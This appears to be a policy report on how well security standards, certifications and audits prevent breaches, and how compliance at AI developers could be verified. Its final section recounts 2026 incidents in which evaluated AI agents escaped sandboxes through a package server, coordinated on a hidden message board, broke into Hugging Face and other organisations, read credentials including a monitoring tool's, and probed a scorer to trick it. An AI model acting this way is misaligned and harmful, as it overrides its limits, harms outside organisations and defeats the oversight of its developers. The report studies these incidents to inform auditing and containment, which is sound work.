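Lapses found at breached companies are weaker evidence for the standard than they may appear, because investigators examine those companies differently from the way assessors examine the rest. An investigator knows that intruders got in and can work backwards from the point of entry until she finds a missing control, while an assessor has a few weeks, no known intrusion to follow, and a client who wants to pass. If a breach prompts the search that finds the lapse, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

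In a fair test, examiners who did not know which companies had been breached would inspect records saved before each breach and the same records from similar companies that had no breach. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even if the industry is right, a customer who sees a certificate from September learns little about the company's security in November.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched a much smaller standard, Cyber Essentials, in 2014. It originated in an analysis of attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The NCSC runs the scheme with the government's technology department.

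The five controls are:

- firewalls that expose only necessary services to the internet
- secure configuration, so that devices run only what they need
- user accounts that give each person only the access their job requires
- protection against malicious software
- prompt installation of security updates

Cyber Essentials requires five controls, although outside advisers suggested many more. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the designers kept to five because each addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. They also considered only attackers on the internet using publicly known tools, who are far less capable than a state trying to steal model weights.

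Cyber Essentials has two levels of checking. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. This is more than self-attestation, but the assessor does not test the systems. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests a sample of the organisation's systems against the same five controls. Both certificates last a year. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the 12 months to June 2025.

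The second level's outside testing can find problems that a company missed even though it answered the first level's questionnaire honestly. When Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, filled in the questionnaire, it thought it already met about 90 percent of the requirements. Its IT manager told the government's evaluators that the outside assessor later found things that "weren't quite right". This is one company, which the evaluators chose as a success story.

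#### The insurance figure

Small British organisations that certify can opt into free cyber insurance. The insurance provider reports that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. In an October 2024 speech published by the UK government, the minister for cyber security cited this figure and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

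Selection could explain some or all of the difference, because certified organisations might have made fewer claims even without the scheme. If their claim rate without it would have been a fraction s of the uncertified rate, the scheme prevented 1 − 0.08/s of their claims, where 0.08 is the observed ratio of the two rates. The scheme prevented 84 percent of claims if s is 0.5, 60 percent if s is 0.2, and 20 percent if s is 0.1. Selection explains the whole difference if s is 0.08, which would mean that certified organisations would have claimed about a twelfth as often anyway.

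Differences in which organisations certify could produce a gap that wide even if certification had no effect. Suppose careful organisations make a claim in 0.2 percent of years and careless ones in 5 percent. If only careful organisations certify, and the uncertified group is half careful and half careless, the uncertified rate is 2.6 percent. Certified organisations would then claim 92 percent less often than uncertified ones.

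This explanation depends on careful organisations being 25 times safer, and much of their care presumably consists of installing updates and restricting access. That makes it an awkward argument for dismissing the scheme. The figure is better evidence that good security practice prevents claims than that a certificate does. The insurance data don't show whether a rule could make careless organisations behave like careful ones.

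Differences in insurance could also matter. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, notes that the free policy covers only £25,000 and is open only to organisations with a turnover under £20 million. Some certified organisations told the evaluators they already had larger policies, so they might claim on those after an attack. Organisations that pay for cyber insurance may also do so because they expect trouble, whereas an organisation can hold the free policy without expecting any.

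The figure has also changed quickly. An earlier version, based on claims from 2022, was an 80 percent reduction compared with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. The rise to 92 percent means that the relative claim rate of certified organisations fell by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.08, while the five controls stayed the same. A small number of claims or a different comparison group could produce this change. The published statements of the 92 percent figure include neither the number of claims nor an adjustment for organisation size or industry.

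#### The government's evaluation

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, without matching the two groups in detail. It considered attacks too infrequent, and companies too reluctant to report them, for a breach count to be useful, so it did not try to produce one.

Eighty-two percent of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, and the evaluators attributed this to overconfidence. If so, confidence is a poor measure of protection for either group. Only one question came close to measuring an outcome, and it covered organisations that used the scheme to manage their suppliers. Eight percent had noticed fewer incidents since they began doing so, 35 percent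 had not, and 57 percent found it too difficult to say.

The evaluation's best evidence on selection came from asking certificate holders how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme. Their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, though the evaluators note that holders may have overrated themselves. One large business said in an interview that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring. But if the ratings are even roughly right, certification changed much less than the insurance figure suggests.

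Other research examines the controls themselves. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 analysis by Such and colleagues of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The five controls countered 99 percent of them, and none were countered without the controls. A 2019 follow-up examined 20 small and medium-sized companies. Of the 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one company, the controls fully countered 69 percent, partly countered 29 percent and did not counter 1.5 percent. The fall from 99 to 69 percent is a reason for caution when applying results from a general list of weaknesses to real companies. Neither study counted attacks, and both assumed that the controls were working.

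#### Requiring the certificate

Selection matters less where everyone has to certify. The NCSC describes a large wealth-management company that asked its more than 2,800 independent partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports that security incidents fell by about 80 percent. Careless partners had to take part as well as careful ones, so this case tests a requirement more directly than the insurance comparison does. But there was no comparison group, and the company may also have improved its security in other ways. Partners who had just passed an assessment that their business depended on may also have become less willing to report incidents.

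The scheme is still voluntary for most British organisations, although some government contracts require it. In the survey, 35 percent of certificate holders gave that requirement as their reason for first certifying. By February 2024 about 31,000 organisations had a certificate, under 1 percent of those eligible. In The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a security think tank, said it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money when so few took part. He was also unsure whether making it compulsory would be worth the cost of enforcement.

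Nobody seems to have compared insurance claims under the two levels of certificate. A comparison would be especially relevant to AI developers, because both levels require the same five controls and differ mainly in whether an outsider tests them. Organisations that choose the stricter level are probably more careful, so the insurer would have to compare organisations of similar size and industry, ideally ones whose customers had chosen the level for them.

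### Hospitals that had to invest and hospitals that chose to

American hospitals are unusually good subjects for this research because they must by law disclose breaches of patient data, and a trade database records which security products they use. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied 2,386 hospitals over five years. They used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the risk of a security failure at each moment among hospitals that have not yet had one.

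Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates afterwards than hospitals that invested in response to one. Selection bias could distort this comparison, because a hospital that responds to a breach has already shown that it was easy to break into, or at least that it could detect a breach.

Kwon and Johnson found that outside pressure reduced the benefit of investing early in security, and concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones. One possible reason is that hospitals under a legal duty buy what the rule specifies rather than what they need. Another is that hospitals that invest voluntarily have better managers, who would have prevented breaches anyway.

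Under either explanation, requirements can still have a benefit, though a smaller one. The result is mainly a reason not to forecast a mandate's effect from organizations that adopted a standard voluntarily. If a standard worked well at the AI developers that adopted it early, a regulator should expect less improvement at those it had to compel.

#### Security for show

Angst and colleagues tried to explain why spending on security so often fails to prevent breaches. They suspected that some hospitals adopt security symbolically, buying products to satisfy outsiders without building them into daily work, while others adopt it substantively. Purchase records don't show this difference, so the researchers inferred it by fitting a statistical model to data on more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. The model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a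 breach changed over time.

Across all hospitals, each additional security product, on a scale that ran up to 10, was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach at the start of the period (odds ratio 1.40, 95 percent interval roughly 1.27 to 1.55). Angst and colleagues had predicted the opposite. To check whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy products, they compared purchases in one year with breaches in later years, and the results barely changed.

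Better detection is one plausible explanation, because the products counted included intrusion-detection software. Hospitals with more valuable data may also buy more protection and attract more attackers. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about advanced security can draw hackers who want to boast of defeating it.

In the group the researchers labelled symbolic, the odds of a breach associated with each security product rose by about 6 percent a year (P = 0.05). In the substantive group, the yearly change was about 2 percent and could easily have been chance. From this, they concluded that symbolic adoption makes security investments less effective.

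In 2005, each additional security product was associated with 46 percent higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and 11 percent lower odds in the symbolic group. With eight years of change added, each product was associated with about 70 percent higher odds in the substantive group and about 40 percent higher odds in the symbolic group by 2013. The 2013 estimates are uncertain, but they give no sign that security products prevented breaches in either group.

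The labels are also partly circular because the model formed the groups from the hospitals' breach histories. A large difference in breaches between the groups is therefore unsurprising. By 2013 the predicted chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only about 2 percent of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so if the model fits the data, the symbolic group contained at most about 5 percent of hospitals.

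The kinds of hospital in each group give some independent support for the symbolic-adoption explanation. Angst and colleagues used theories of how organisations behave to predict seven traits of symbolic adopters, and six predictions held. Older, smaller and for-profit hospitals, for instance, were more likely to be in the group with rising breaches. The exception was teaching hospitals, which were less likely to be in that group. But breaches may have risen at small, old hospitals simply because they had fewer security staff. Nobody visited the hospitals in the symbolic group to see whether they were using their products.

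The two hospital studies also show how much the count depends on the definition of a breach. Both searched the same databases for 2005 to 2010, but Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues found 515, probably because they counted a breach at a parent company as a breach at all its hospitals. That choice is defensible because most hospital groups share patient records, but it means that one theft can appear dozens of times in the data. A regulator would face the same choice with developers that share a cloud provider, and should settle the definition before it starts counting.

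### American defence suppliers

Companies that supply the US defence department are a closer match for AI developers in that foreign intelligence services want to steal their designs. Since the end of 2017, suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the US standards institute. At first they did little more than accept a contract clause. From late 2020 they also had to score themselves and send the government the result. A perfect score is 110, and a company subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score is −203.

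In *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems* (2019), the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently apply many required controls, such as using strong passwords and multifactor authentication and fixing known weaknesses. The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common these failures were among all contractors. In 2023 the inspector general reviewed five years of audits and described many of the same weaknesses.

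According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a self-assessed score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142, a difference of more than three-quarters of the length of the scale. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Most companies' scores were presumably closer to the truth, since prosecutors pursue the worst cases, but the government had no routine way to tell which ones were.

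#### The move to outside certification

The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly keeps the existing requirements and changes who checks them.

| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | The 110 from NIST | The supplier or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The 110 plus 24 more | An outside assessor and then the government, every three years |

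The department began writing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. During the first year, most contracts require only self-assessments. Under the published timetable, outside certification becomes a normal condition of level 2 contracts on 10 November 2026, when the second phase begins, and the scheme applies in full from November 2028. In early October 2026, the move to outside certification, which is the main change, was still about a month away. The department has estimated that roughly a third of its suppliers will eventually need an outside certificate.

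CMMC addresses inflated scores but leaves some older problems. Suppliers choose and pay their assessors at level 2. A company with a score of 88 can receive a conditional certificate, which expires if the company doesn't fix everything that is missing within 180 days. This is sensible as long as someone checks the fixes. Assessments take place every three years, and between them a senior official only signs a yearly statement that the company still complies. Verizon's figures suggest that many companies will fall out of full compliance well before their next assessment, although the threat of prosecution for a false statement gives officials more reason to check compliance before they sign.

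It is too early to say whether outside certification reduces thefts from suppliers. The audits and the MORSECORP case are good evidence that self-attestation can fail badly, but they concern missing controls rather than stolen designs.

### How the evidence compares

The table ranks the evidence by how much it reveals about breaches under a required standard, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
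|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Johnson | Voluntary investment helped more than required investment | Hospitals that volunteer may be better run |
| Angst and colleagues | More security products went with more breaches | Better detection could explain it, and groups were inferred |
| Wealth manager's mandate | About 80 percent fewer incidents | No comparison group |
| Cyber Essentials insurance claims | 92 percent fewer claims | Careful organisations certify first |
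| Verizon's breach investigations | No breached company fully compliant | Investigators knew there had been a breach |
| Pye Tait Consulting | Most certificate holders felt better protected | So did organisations without a certificate |

The hospital studies rank first because they use recorded breaches at thousands of organisations and their methods can be scrutinised. They are observational, though, and do not clearly agree on whether security spending prevents breaches. The wealth manager's result ranks above the insurance figure because its partners had to certify however careful they were, but that order is debatable. The table leaves out the analyses by Such and colleagues and the defence audits because they cover controls rather than breaches.

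The safest conclusion for AI developers is that a certificate does not guarantee protection against a breach. Hannaford, Heartland and Target show that a company can pass an assessment and lose its data within months. These cases can't be used to estimate how many thefts a standard prevents, because they have no comparison group.

The rollout of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) could provide a randomized trial of whether required certification reduces breaches. The defence department could choose at random which level 2 suppliers must obtain an outside certificate a year earlier than the rest. As an illustration, if 2 percent of suppliers had a serious breach each year and each group had 10,000 suppliers, the department would expect about 200 breaches in the later group. If certification prevented a quarter of them, there would be about 150 in the earlier group, and the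 trial would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

Suppliers must already report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours, but newly certified suppliers might detect more incidents, so their reports could rise even if breaches did not. The department would therefore also need a measure that does not depend on suppliers' reports, such as hiring testers to attack a random sample of suppliers with and without certification. There are too few AI developers for a trial of this size, so a regulator would have to use the result from defence suppliers and judge how well it applied to AI developers. Both industries face state-backed thieves, but NIST's 110 requirements were not written for computing clusters that train AI models.

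## How compliance is verified in computer systems

An assessor can check a computer control by reading about it, asking staff about it or trying it out, and each method misses faults that another would catch. Software can repeat some of these checks every night, and some chips can sign a statement of which programs they have loaded. But the assessor always has to trust something, often a record or a machine that the audited company controls. Researchers have measured the resources that some of these techniques use, but do not appear to have measured whether any of them reduces thefts or escapes at an AI developer, so the case for them rests mostly on argument.

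### One control, three methods

SP 800-53A, NIST's handbook for assessing security controls, describes three methods. Assessors *examine* documents, settings and records, *interview* people about the control, and *test* the control by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies these methods to companies that hold sensitive government data.

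A rule might require that test workloads, meaning the models and programs a developer runs in a sandbox, cannot reach the internet. NIST's nearest equivalent is "deny by default, allow by exception", under which the network blocks every connection that nobody has approved. Containing a model requires restricting outbound traffic, and the control covers this as well as inbound traffic, according to CSF Tools' *SC-7(5)*, a web copy of an older edition of the control.

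An assessor would examine this control by reading the network diagrams, firewall settings and traffic records. She could find a rule that permits too much, but she would miss a connection not shown on the diagram, such as one an engineer added for an old experiment. She could also miss a difference between the firewall's settings file and the settings in use.

Interviews can reveal practices that no document mentions. For example, an engineer might tell an auditor that his team lifts a network restriction whenever a test needs to download software. But staff may know only their own part of the system, or describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do. They also have little reason to admit a violation when their employer will read the report.

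To test whether a sandbox blocks outside connections, the assessor would run a program inside it that tries to reach her own server outside. If the program connects, the control has failed, even if the documents describe it as working. A failed connection shows only that the routes she tried were closed from that machine at that moment. Approved exceptions are harder to test. For example, the rules may let a sandbox fetch software from an internal server. If that server can reach the internet, a model that takes control of it can too, even though the sandbox would pass a simple connection test.

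Ross and Pillitteri let assessors choose among these methods and set no minimum number. A company can therefore be found to satisfy the requirement without anyone having tried to connect. Coverage is also adjustable, and NIST describes the basic level as a representative sample of the items. Because a model needs only one open route, a regulator would have to require the test and specify which machines it covers. The guide allows a finding of "other than satisfied" when an assessor could not get enough information, so withholding evidence does not guarantee a pass.

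### Automated checks and simulated attacks

A configuration scanner with permission to read each machine flags every setting that differs from a list of required settings. It can check thousands of servers overnight, so auditors don't need to sample the machines it covers. A clean result proves that those machines reported the right settings at the time of the scan. The auditor still has to trust that the company's inventory is complete and that the reported settings are real, since malicious firmware could falsify them. Automated checking is well established in ordinary computing. Ross and Pillitteri include procedures for regular vulnerability scans, a related technique, and NIST restructured its handbook to support automated tools. Even established tools can work poorly, and the payment card scanners missed known vulnerabilities.

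A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record visible. The logging software adds to each entry a hash of the previous entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the company edits last month's record of a network connection, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches it. The company could recalculate every later hash to hide the edit, so it must send the latest one to an outsider regularly, say every hour.

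The auditor can then check whether anyone has changed the log since the company sent the fingerprint. She still has to trust the machines that wrote the entries, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal false entries or events that were never recorded. The technique is old, but Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure for the highest of their four assurance levels, which they consider infeasible today.

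In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break in under agreed rules. They need a defined target and enough time. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that the attackers found no way in during the time they had. The auditor has to trust the attackers' skill and the choice of target, since a company can steer them away from its weakest systems. Penetration testing is an established trade, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors draw on it. To test whether a sandbox can contain a model, the attackers would have to start inside it with the model's permissions and look for a way out.

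A planted violation tests whether anyone notices when a control fails, so it checks people as well as software. Airports, for example, send staff through security with fake weapons. At an AI developer, the auditor could have a trusted employee open a route from one sandbox to a harmless outside server, send marked data through it, and time the security team's response. By the sampling arithmetic for servers, a team that catches 30 out of 30 planted violations can claim with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10 percent of similar ones. The auditor must also trust that nobody warned the team and that real violations would resemble the planted ones, though a model trying to avoid notice might behave quite differently. There seem to be no published detection rates from such tests of an AI developer's network controls, so this method is less proven there than scanning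 or penetration testing.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, which an outsider can check remotely. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD processors. A small separate processor on the chip computes a hash of the software that a virtual machine starts with, then signs it with a key derived from fuses that AMD set during manufacturing. The outsider checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the hash with that of software she has approved. If both match, she has evidence that a genuine AMD chip started the approved software.

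An auditor could use these reports to check compliance with the internet rule. She would review the sandbox software, record its hash, and require a matching report before each test run, so she would no longer have to rely on the company's statement of which version it ran. But a matching report identifies the software without showing that it is safe. If the approved sandbox has a flaw that lets a model out, every machine running it will still produce a valid report. The report also covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so it does not reveal a later break-in, an open route elsewhere in the network, or a machine that never produced a report.

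The auditor must trust the chip maker and its firmware. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted the secret behind the signatures from one early generation of these chips and could then forge reports. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software. If an old version with a known flaw is still on the list, a company can run that version and still pass the check.

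Physical access is a larger problem for audits. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The chip encrypts its memory, but identical data at the same address produces identical encrypted text, which the attacker can use to extract secrets. These attacks are harder to carry out in a cloud company's guarded data centre because outsiders cannot reach the machines.

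AMD designed its system to protect a customer's data from the software of the cloud company that hosts it, while trusting that company not to tamper with the hardware. In an audit, the company being checked may own the data centre and so be able to open the machines. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a form of attestation for large AI models, also does not cover physical attacks, including swapping one AI chip for another. Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would reduce this risk. Otherwise, the auditor would need seals or surprise visits as well as signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that no hardware can be completely tamper-proof, so the goal should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections.

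Confidential computing is ready for some AI work, but not yet for a whole training cluster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls NVIDIA's system the most mature of its kind aimed at AI. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much it slowed one server with eight accelerators. Running models was about 1 to 3 percent slower with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40 percent slower with some standard software. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test security or measure the connections between servers that a training cluster depends on. Some of NVIDIA's tools for tracing the chips' work are disabled in this mode to prevent leaks, which also limits what an auditor's monitoring software can observe.

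Attestation can also let an auditor test a model without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which both sides first use a signed report to confirm that an isolated machine is running the software they agreed on. The developer then sends the machine the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The machine runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a statement that ties the result to that model and that test. The statement goes into a public log so that a customer can later check whether the model answering her questions is the one the auditor tested.

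The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors because the isolated machine had no accelerators. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an accelerator without this protection. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable accelerators to cut the overhead to about five times, and later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest it could be far lower. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

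### Keeping results up to date

Even an accurate audit finding describes a system only at the time it was checked. Suppose engineers change a test environment five times a week, and each change has a 0.5 percent chance of opening a route to the internet that nobody notices. If an audit correctly finds the environment closed, the chance that it is still closed is about 52 percent after six months (0.995¹³⁰) and about 27 percent after a year.

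Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and those about governance, such as who may approve a release, last longest. This ranking is not based on measurements. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits.

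Brundage and colleagues would base the frequency of each check on how quickly the thing being checked changes. For a rule restricting internet access from sandboxes, a yearly review could cover who may approve exceptions. Testers would try to escape the sandbox after each new version of its software. A small program in each sandbox could try to reach an outside server every few minutes and raise an alarm if it succeeded.

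Each of these checks can fail. The small program tries only the routes its developers thought of, and staff who receive many false alarms may ignore a real one. A review triggered by an event depends on someone reporting the event, so the auditor should receive change notices directly from the company's systems rather than from a manager.

A certificate can also expire when its assumptions stop being true. Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and a material change would suspend or downgrade it until someone had reviewed the change. Payment card certificates, by contrast, stayed in force at Hannaford, Heartland and Target while thieves were stealing data. There is no consensus on what counts as a material change. If every update counted, a developer's certificate would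 nearly always be suspended, but a developer allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call every change minor. The rule can be simple for a narrow control. For example, any change to a sandbox's network settings can start an automatic retest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The levels do not rate the company's safeguards, so auditors could conclude with near certainty, at a high AAL, that the safeguards are very poor.

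| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor assumes | What the audit should detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures |
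| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, with hardware checks and short-notice visits | Nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

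The last column describes what the levels are meant to achieve, but nobody has tested an AAL-3 audit on a company that was trying to hide something. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and gave early and late 2027 as possible dates if major investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2, rising to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

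AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 would do little to verify compliance with the internet rule, because an auditor who mainly queries models through their public interface would have to rely on the company's description of its sandboxes. At AAL-2, the auditor could read sampled logs and question the engineers. The auditor would monitor the systems continuously, with authority to enter any of them, only at AAL-3. A law that required an infrastructure audit but specified only the lowest level could therefore leave most of the infrastructure unexamined.

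The top two levels also depend on finding training runs that a company does not disclose. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies that disguise their work. Chips that securely counted their own calculations would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of them into use. If AAL-4 needs such chips, late 2027 is too early for it. Auditors might manage without them by combining weaker evidence, such as electricity bills, purchase records and surprise visits to data centres.

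### Auditors as a route for theft

Foreign intelligence services can also recruit or hack auditors who have deep access. If 200 employees can reach a developer's most sensitive systems, and an audit adds ten people who each pose the same risk, the risk from insiders rises by about 5 percent. But an auditing firm that works for all the leading developers is a more attractive target than any one employee, because a single break-in could expose secrets from every client. Its reports would also help an attacker, since they list weaknesses that the developers may not have fixed yet.

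Companies may object that audits could expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer this objection with methods from company mergers, in which buyers examine a rival's secrets before deciding whether to buy it. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, which makes large files hard to copy. But they can still remember what they read, and the company could watch what they examine and prepare for the next test. The audit would need a workspace that prevents theft without showing the company the auditor's methods.

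A company can also protect its most sensitive material by letting only a few members of the audit team see it, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or by having separate auditors each examine a different part of the company. This limits the damage one person can do, but makes it easier to miss a weakness where two parts meet, such as a secure sandbox connected to an insecure software server. A lead auditor would have to see enough of each part to notice such connections.

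An AI system could also read the secret records and give the auditor only a summary. This would expose the least information, but the summary might leave out an important detail. If the developer's own model wrote it, the auditor would be relying on a product of the company she was auditing. She would at least need to choose the questions herself and check a random sample of the summaries against the original records.

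Auditors can often check infrastructure without access to the sensitive assets it protects. To check who can copy the model weights, for example, an auditor needs an accurate list of permissions and a way to test it, but not the weights themselves. Attestation could further reduce what auditors need to see where the hardware supports it. Companies may cite security to keep auditors away from embarrassing systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do, and that disputes go to a mediator.

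### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at banks and companies listed on a stock exchange, and suggest that AI developers adopt it. Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Because they work there all year, they could plant violations every month and check that engineers had repaired the faults an outsider found. Using internal auditors would also give fewer additional people an opportunity to steal from the company than bringing in outsiders would.

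As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers covered a company's overall controls as well as particular models and security certifications. Internal audit could fill some of that gap, for example by examining the internal use of unreleased models, which outside tests seldom cover. A company could also hire outside specialists to work under an internal head of audit, who would decide how much sensitive information each specialist could see.

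Reporting to the board protects internal auditors from middle managers but not from the company, which still employs them. The protection is weaker if the founder dominates the board. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Internal auditors have at least as strong a conflict of interest as an outside auditor paid by the company, because an outside auditor can have other clients. An outside auditor could still save time by using the internal auditors' results, as long as she rechecked a random sample of them.

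## What the 2026 escapes from AI test environments show about missing checks

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that a model had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test of its hacking skills. The companies have published enough about some of these cases to judge, roughly, whether a checklist, an audit or continuous monitoring would have stopped the break-ins.

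Every such judgement is an inference made with hindsight, which the investigators of payment card breaches also had. None of the four developers appears to have published how often its staff did not act on a warning and no harm followed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case centres on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplies software packages other programs need, and that server could reach the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published both a technical report that reconstructs the events and a shorter account.

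By 26 May, agents in training runs had used the package server to get onto the internet without permission. They had also begun leaving messages for one another on it, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. An internal team noticed both problems around then, but the training runs and evaluations continued.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but nobody discovered this until 5 July.

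The agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the server, so they shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server, removed a password shared by many sandboxes, fixed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. Staff had noticed the message board at least twice by then, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know it existed or why it mattered.

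OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed the day before, but agents got through about 35 hours later, early on 8 July. They set up a new message board and found leaked passwords of Hugging Face users online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. In a review summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

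Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert, about unusual use of credentials, led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and it disclosed the link the next day.

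OpenAI's two accounts differ on the missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but in the shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

### Tests at an outside firm

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces these runs to a test environment at Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company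 knew.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion. In another incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

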